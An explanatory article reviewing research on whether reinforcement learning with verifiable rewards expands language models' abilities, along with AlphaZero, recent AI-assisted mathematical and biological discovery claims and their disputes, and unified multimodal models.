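If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem but lowers it to 0% on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

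As with Veo 3, pass@k counts lucky guesses, and a rare success is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A language model also gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. Claims about what a model "could" do therefore make sense only for a stated number of attempts.

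Failure is hard to interpret too. A problem that the model solves in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in all 256 attempts. Some problems that seem to become solvable after training may therefore have been solvable before.

### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against new abilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. In mathematics, the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook the trained models. On the Minerva problem set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

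Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check for lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one. Guessing is a smaller concern in programming, where a lucky answer would have to pass every test.

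Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models wrote kinds of solutions that the base models were already likely to write. They concluded that current RLVR makes good solutions more likely without adding new ways of reasoning, and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could learn new ways of reasoning. They do not claim that this limit applies to all reinforcement learning, and suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it.

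Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, selected 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RLVR, when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 solutions to each. However, its average success rate on these problems was already 23.5% per attempt, so the result is weak evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

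In another of their experiments, much of the improvement came from marking answers correctly rather than from better mathematics. The verifier accepted an answer only if the model marked it in a required way, and accuracy measured like this rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers ignored the marking, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. They produced a similar improvement without training by strengthening a few features of the base model's internal activity, most of them linked to layout, such as the start of a new paragraph.

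Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. They raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after RLVR without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised the model's score only to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RLVR.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps, accuracy without regard to marking rose from 0.300 to 0.408, which they call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They say shorter training had seemed to reach a limit because the training schedule kept shrinking the changes to the weights. Accuracy started to rise again once the size of the changes stayed constant.

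The gain is weak evidence of a new ability, though. It is an increase in the single-attempt success rate, which sharpening alone could improve, and Du and colleagues give no margin of error. ProRL, a 2025 project they cite for the opposing view, reports that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Cai and colleagues tested this range directly. They had each model try its training problems 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model being trained rarely or never solved. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. They wanted to help the model succeed occasionally, because reinforcement learning can then make those successes more common.

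This curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pass@256 on MATH-500 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after ordinary RLVR and 88.0% after the curriculum.

This shows that training can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts, but reinforcement learning may not be solely responsible, because the teacher's solutions brought in information from outside the model. Cai and colleagues compare only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so their results can't separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

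### Combining skills

A model could also gain an ability by learning to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Lifan Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach this, but its own experiments gave a different result. They used chains of small algebra problems, where each answer was needed to solve the next problem. When earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's performance on chains of three to five. When fine-tuning had included only single problems, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the model could do each step.

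Other experiments suggest that models can learn individual skills without being able to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. They did better when the skills were closely related. When a problem needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training models on the combined tasks because this also improves the individual skills, while training on the skills separately may not teach models to combine them.

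These results make sense if the model needs an occasional success to learn from. A model that has learned to link two steps will sometimes link three, and reinforcement learning can reward those successes, but it has nothing to reward if the model never links steps. This may also explain the conflict with Yuan's result, if the models in that study sometimes combined skills before reinforcement learning.

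### Agents that search for information

An agent with a search tool may have to look up both facts in a two-hop question, such as who directed a film and what the director's nationality is. Repeated attempts with only one search each won't help, because the agent needs the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches in each. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions that required two searches, then tested it on 100 new questions in which the second search depended on the first. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the base model solved 77 questions and the trained model solved 81. With one attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 33.5%. Yue and colleagues found the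 reverse pattern.

But the difference at 64 attempts comes from only six questions, of which the trained model gained five and lost one. A split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three.

A second comparison is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the test questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy could not, and the copy solved only one that the other model could not. The copy's searches had also become much less varied. Reinforcement learning may therefore have preserved useful strategies that training on expert solutions removed.

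Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that training mostly shifted probability between strategies the base model already had, although they describe the result as an expansion of the model's abilities. The trained model more often turned what it found in its searches into a correct answer, but it did not learn to make longer chains of searches.

### A few decisions in a long solution

Sharpening can mean making likely outputs even more likely, as a low temperature does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could replace RLVR in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a sampling method that raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power and rescales the results. If a correct solution has a probability of 20% and a wrong one 30%, this method makes the wrong one about five times as likely as the correct one. RLVR can favour the correct one because the verifier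 identifies it.

On MATH-500, this method raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter base model from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME problems, the method brought no consistent improvement. RLVR therefore does more than sharpen all of the base model's preferences equally.

To find which token choices mattered, the researchers ran the base model and its trained version together on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's token whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and the base model's token otherwise. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but they raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model alone reached 19.3%, so these tokens accounted for 90.5% of its gain.

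Starting the base model's solution with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The later borrowed tokens contributed more. They included "Wait" before a check for double counting, but in a sample of successful solutions, about three quarters of them were ordinary changes of wording. Making the base model write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its accuracy to 4.5%, so the timing and context mattered.

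Solutions in this experiment averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is still around 250 borrowed tokens. Each one also affects everything the base model writes after it. The experiment shows that the base model could write most of a good solution once something else made certain choices for it, but not that it could reliably make those choices itself.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, in line with the findings of Yue and colleagues. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say these results do not show that RLVR created solutions the base model could never have written.

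### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways that can explain much of the conflict:

- Task: a base model that already knows how to solve school mathematics problems needs only to do so more reliably. A task with several dependent steps leaves more room for improvement, as long as the model sometimes completes it.
- Duration: in the experiment by Du and colleagues, 86% of the strengthening of internal features happened in the first 50 training steps and mostly affected layout. Gains in reasoning came later, so a short experiment could miss them.
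- Base model: Du and colleagues found gains of about 10 to 15 percentage points for a base model pretrained for mathematics, but little for versions that had already received further training. A model without a skill has more to gain, but it also earns fewer rewards.
- Outside help: the clearest extension of what a model could solve came from the curriculum, which used a teacher's solutions.

The base model's apparent starting level also depends on how researchers test it. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, ordinary RLVR appeared to extend Qwen3-8B's abilities considerably, raising its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%. But in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the less trained Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68.3% of AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 with the same number of attempts. The 12.2% may therefore partly reflect the test conditions, such as the prompt or the permitted answer length.

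These studies support a fairly narrow conclusion, since none varied the task, training duration and base model together, and their models had at most 32 billion parameters. Short RLVR on mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and there is some evidence that longer training, combined tasks and outside help can extend the range of problems a model solves.

The distinction also becomes less important when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the task about 36% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now do a task it almost never completed before.

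### AlphaZero

Reinforcement learning can produce great skill without any base model to draw on. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It started with random weights and the rules of each game, and had no human games to learn from.

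AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches by simulating many possible continuations. It favours moves that have a high p, have led to good positions, or have not yet been explored much. It then converts the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move.

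Suppose the network gives a surprising move a probability of only 2%, but the search finds that it leads to a strong position. The program then explores the move more, perhaps in 60 of 100 simulations. The move's probability in π is then 60%, so training raises the probability that the network gives it. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and can spend more time on the positions that follow. The program can thus learn from moves that its network would rarely have chosen.

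After each game, the training algorithm adjusts the weights θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game. The first term brings the network's estimate closer to the result, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to those found by the search. The third keeps the weights small. The improved network then plays more games against itself.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after 4 hours of training. It overtook Elmo, the 2017 shogi champion, in less than 2 hours, and AlphaGo Lee, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, in 8 hours. These times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating games. The table shows the results of the 100-game matches that followed, with one minute per move.

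| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. The programs ran on different hardware, so they did not play with equal computing power. During training, AlphaZero also rediscovered the 12 most common human chess openings.

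*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. However, only the method was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network had not learned to play shogi.

Three features of these games made this possible. The rules are exact, so the program can work out the consequences of any move without trying it in the real world. Every game has a clear result, so the reward is always correct. And the program can play as many games as its computers allow, against an opponent that is always about as strong as it is. One side can win even when both play badly, so a beginner still gets useful rewards, whereas a language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets none.

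The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so AlphaZero needed computation rather than more data to find them. Mathematics is partly similar when a program can check the answers, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually relies on a fixed list of problems, which may be too easy or too hard, though some newer systems invent their own. A company choosing a strategy has no exact rules to simulate, may wait years for a result, and can't replay the same year.

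## Have AI systems found things nobody knew?

Mathematics resembles chess in one useful way, since a program can check a finished proof much as it can check who won a game. Most of the strong claims that AI has discovered something therefore come from mathematics. A claim of this kind has to meet four conditions:

1. The result was unknown, so that nobody had already published it or worked it out privately.
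2. The result is correct, and someone other than the developer can confirm it.
3. The training data did not contain it in another form, such as an old paper that uses different terms.
4. The developer states what people contributed, for example by choosing the problem or suggesting a method.

A claim from OpenAI failed the first condition in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then a vice president there, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had only found existing solutions. A problem can stay listed as open for years because nobody has noticed its solution. AI tools have since helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, but Scientific American describes most of that help as an improved kind of literature search, which is useful to mathematicians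 but only retrieves known results.

### How a search loop finds new results

A language model can contribute to a discovery even if most of its suggestions are bad, provided a program can pick out the good ones. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which worked this way. One problem they applied it to concerns lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be.

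For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Without a 2, three digits can't all be different, so three lists on a line would have to be identical. The same trick gives 2⁸ = 256 lists for n = 8, but mathematicians had already found a cap set with 496. FunSearch looked for a larger one in four steps:

1. People wrote a program that goes through all the lists in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line. They left the function that sets the priorities for the model to improve.
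2. The language model received a few priority functions that had worked well and wrote a new one.
3. A computer ran the program with the new function and measured the resulting cap set.
4. The best functions went into a database, which supplied the examples for the next prompt.

After many rounds, FunSearch produced a function that builds a cap set of 512 lists. Any two lists determine the third list on their line, so a program can verify the result by checking about 131,000 pairs.

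The model's weights did not change during the search. The improvement came from selection, which lets small successes accumulate. Suppose a better function needs three changes, each of which the model makes once in 1,000 attempts. All three would occur together about once in a billion attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, the loop can keep the first one and build on it, so it needs only about 3,000 attempts. If the score rises only when all three are in place, the loop has nothing to select, just as reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when every attempt fails.

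AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to larger pieces of code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model "mutates" some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only the highest-ranked correct programs return to the database. The system keeps these programs varied so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

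One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. Shmuel Winograd had also reached 48 in the 1960s, but his method works only if ab = ba for all the entries. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so his method, unlike Strassen's, does not work when applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method was new because it needs only 48 multiplications without this restriction.

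People contribute a lot to such results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The language model may be easier to replace. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### Erdős problems that were really open

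In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, and related techniques soon solved other problems.

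A single success does not show how often a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested five AI systems on the same 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open conjectures for their difficulty and interest. Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The systems had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%).

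The test meets the first condition unusually well. The models also could not have copied a published proof, because none existed when they were trained. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's web page, reports that no model tested had training data from after June 2026. The main idea of a proof could still have come from an older paper on a different problem.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these, but the total includes work from any source with any budget, so it does not measure one model's performance.

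The models had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in steps a computer can check. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement matches the original problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgot to write "greater than 2", a model could disprove the statement by using 2 as a counterexample. Lean would accept the disproof, but the real conjecture would still be open. To prevent this, Epoch took most of its statements from an existing public library and had Bloom review the ones Epoch's software had translated.

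### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down.

The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth outside force. The claim is that, for every positive viscosity (the fluid's resistance to flowing), there is a force for which the total energy stays bounded but the speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. The written rules of the prize allow an outside force, but most people who refer to the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the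 proof does not address that version. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that eligibility for the prize rests on "a controversial loophole". OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

Mathematicians think the proof is correct but have learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the Lean version compiled as expected and that the community seems to agree the proof is right, but that the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans". Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of it in a readable form in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematics. *Part II* followed in November 2026.

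The human contribution is harder to establish. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who showed how fluids can break down under a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year extending this to smooth forces with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They found breakdowns for two related systems of equations and published them the day before OpenAI's announcement.

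OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. Even a false rumour can help by suggesting which problem is within reach. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI knew much more about his approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using his and Alpöge's prompts or proofs, and nobody outside the company has been able to settle the matter.

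### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unnamed internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company claims results on about 9% of them. It says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

If a model offered a plausible proof for each of 4,000 problems and one expert needed a week to check each proof by hand, checking them all would take 77 years. A proof checker removes most of this work, but only for proofs that have been translated into Lean. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched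 the original problems.

The most striking claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that the real part is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI claims in its manuscript that it is never above 7/8, which by symmetry means it is never below 1/8 either. Earlier proofs had excluded only thin regions next to 0 and 1, which narrow as the imaginary part grows. If the claim is right, the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10⁸.

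This result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) already claims a stronger version, produced with help from Codex and also formalised in Lean. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) is more cautious and uses the 7/8 result only as an explicit assumption, without examining the proof.

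OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* lists faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof could also fail, because it depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody has confirmed.

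Mistakes are common in human mathematics too. When the startup Axiom Math formalised a famous theorem about symmetry, it reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. But mathematicians can usually follow a published paper well enough to repair it. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of OpenAI's manuscripts unreadable and says a journal would reject them without review.

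OpenAI has disclosed little about how people contributed to the October results, and it published prompts for only ten of them. OpenAI's own account of ten earlier results, announced in August, is more explicit. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, while the AI system generated the mathematical arguments.

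### Are these only recombinations?

A common objection is that the models combine methods people had already invented, and in some cases there is good evidence for this. One of the August results concerns games in which separated players share quantum entanglement, and how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds grows. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version in 2016, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI proof starts where his paper stopped and goes further with techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew. Similarly, the manuscript on the zeta function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

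The usual reply is that much human discovery works the same way. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended an existing programme, and mathematicians regularly make progress by applying a known technique to a new area. Known parts can also be hard to combine. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem a month earlier, and it made little progress.

The objection is therefore often right that the techniques were already known, but it does not show that the results were. Unlike an image generator's first green triangle, the first proof of an open conjecture is new to everyone, even if every technique in it is familiar.

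The objection is stronger against the larger claim that models can invent concepts as original as the best human ones. Most of these results answer questions people had already asked, so they are weak evidence about whether a system could choose worthwhile problems. The originality of the proofs also varies, and there is no settled way to measure it. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes testing whether a search program with a fixed budget could recover each step of a formal proof from the steps before it and a library of known results. A proof with many steps that the program can't recover would count as less trivial. This measures how hard a proof is to find by that kind of search, which may differ from what mathematicians mean by a new idea.

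### An enzyme system that someone may already have found

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes. Anthropic says it narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

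Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had not published their findings. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he found the enzymes in 2022 and uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about them to Claude. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

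Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only the discovery of the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern more than a year earlier. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

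If both accounts are accurate, Claude independently rediscovered something that a small group already knew, which would be impressive but not new. If Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the claim would also fail the third condition. The finding's importance is unclear too, because nobody has shown what the system does or whether it can edit genes. The agents found the pattern in less than a day, but biologists will need experiments to answer those questions.

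### Research that only experts can judge

Even in mathematics, checking a result takes a lot of work without a formal proof. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose setters already had solutions. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that it is hard to establish whether answers to such problems are correct without expert review.

AI research has a similar difficulty. A program can confirm that code runs and calculate a score, but it can't easily check whether an experiment answers an open-ended question. Suppose AI agents take on the research question of an unpublished paper. Their code might run without errors and score well, and a search loop that selects by score would then keep the result. The researchers who wrote the paper might still reject the conclusion because the experiments tested something else.

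## Would joining existing models and tools produce general capability?

AlphaEvolve, which found a new method for multiplying matrices, combines a language model with a program that scores the model's suggestions. Combining many more parts, each able to do something the others can't, might produce general capability. Developers can train one network on many kinds of data, so that the same weights handle text, pictures and movement, or they can keep the models separate and let a language model call them as needed.

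### Turning everything into tokens

A language model predicts the next token in a sequence, and the tokens don't have to represent words. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, used this fact to train a single network called Gato on 604 tasks. They included chatting, captioning pictures, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Each kind of data needed its own conversion:

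- Text became pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Pictures became squares of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order.
- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints, went through a formula that squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1. The program then divided this range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000. A squeezed value of 0.5 falls in bin 768, so its token is 32,768.

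A recording of a robot then becomes one long sequence that alternates between sensor measurements and the robot's actions. Gato learned to predict the text and actions in such sequences, but not the pictures. To control a robot, a program gives Gato the latest measurements, turns the tokens Gato predicts back into motor commands, and repeats.

Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The experts were mostly specialist programs, and Gato had learned to imitate their recorded behaviour. Covering so many tasks made Gato worse at Atari. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average person at 44.

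Reed and colleagues left four more tasks out of training to see whether training on the others would help Gato learn them. Ideally, Gato would have learned each task from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time. A picture of 128 × 128 pixels takes 64 tokens, so at most 16 pictures would fit, while a block-stacking demonstration lasts 400 steps. They therefore fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations.

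The results depended on how much the new task had in common with the old ones. Training on all the data helped most with swinging a pole upright and with a simulated assembly task, neither of which uses images. Training on only text and images did not help with the pole and made the assembly results worse. That training did help in a 3D game about collecting apples, perhaps because the game looks fairly natural. In Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.

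Gato also learned a new task on a real robot. All its earlier stacking data showed a red block going on top of a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Broad training had made the new task much easier to learn, but Gato still needed nearly three hours of demonstrations. *RoboCat* (2023), a later robot model, also began with a small set of demonstrations, then practised the task and collected more data by itself.

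### Text and pictures in one network

Unlike Gato, the unified models of 2025 and 2026 can generate pictures as well as take them in. Many of them combine two familiar training tasks, predicting the next token of text and removing noise from pictures. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models like this from scratch, using

loss = (text loss) + 3 × (image loss)

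The same network processes the text and the pictures, so a caption can affect the picture that follows it, and a picture can affect the words that follow.

Tong and colleagues found that training on general data can help a model more than extra training on the task itself. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of ordinary text, captioned images or video. All the models trained on mixed data did better than the first model.

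They found something similar when a model had to predict what a moving robot's camera would show next. The model received four frames and a movement written as ordinary text. Raising the share of navigation data above 1% of the 200 billion training tokens brought no noticeable improvement. One percent is still 2 billion tokens, so the model had trained for the task, but most of the ability seems to have come from the other data.

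### Answering questions about yellow without being able to draw it

A network that both generates pictures and answers questions about them might be able to apply a concept it learns in one task to the other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, tests this with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. In one experiment, the researchers removed every yellow object from the picture-generation data but kept yellow in the captions and questions about pictures. In another, they did the reverse. They repeated this with other colours and with shapes, sizes, numbers of objects and positions.

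Models did not transfer what they learned about colours and shapes between answering questions and drawing. A model that had learned to answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than a model that had never encountered yellow. Models did transfer what they learned about sizes, numbers and positions from answering questions to drawing, but almost nothing the other way, apart from a small benefit for counting.

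A network can therefore use a concept in one task but not in another, even though the tasks share many weights. This is a stricter limit than failing to draw a green triangle, because the model had trained on yellow itself.

However, when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing colours and shapes, models that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it faster. Their average accuracy during fine-tuning was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of models with no such experience. Having answered questions about a colour did not similarly help models learn to draw it.

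On ordinary images, the same researchers found that learning to describe pictures improved picture generation. Learning to generate pictures made little difference to how well the fine-tuned models answered questions about pictures, even when they added 200 billion tokens of generation data to 50 billion tokens of image-description data.

### Why other studies find gains or losses

The effect of training one model to both understand and generate pictures depends partly on how much of the network the two tasks share. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares several arrangements built from the same small language model. When text and pictures used all the same weights, training on both tasks slightly raised the score on questions about visual detail, from 60.7 to 61.8. But the generated pictures got worse, and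 a score that estimates how much people would like them fell from 7.05 to 5.92.

When all pictures went through a separate set of weights, picture generation improved from 57.6 to 63.5 on a test of following prompts, but scores for reading text and charts fell from 66.8 to 62.1. A third arrangement, which gave separate weights only to the pictures being generated, scored 64.0 on generation and 72.1 on reading. That model was also trained to reconstruct partly hidden images, so the arrangement may not explain the whole improvement.

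The tasks also have to require the same knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained a model to solve geometry problems and to draw and edit geometric diagrams. The drawing practice raised its score on one set of geometry problems from 59.9 to 65.4, and on a more general mathematics test from 60.1 to 63.2. When the model practised describing the same diagrams instead, the first score rose to 63.6 and the second fell to 59.1. On these tests, drawing the diagrams was therefore useful in itself, but on another set of geometry problems, writing descriptions helped slightly more.

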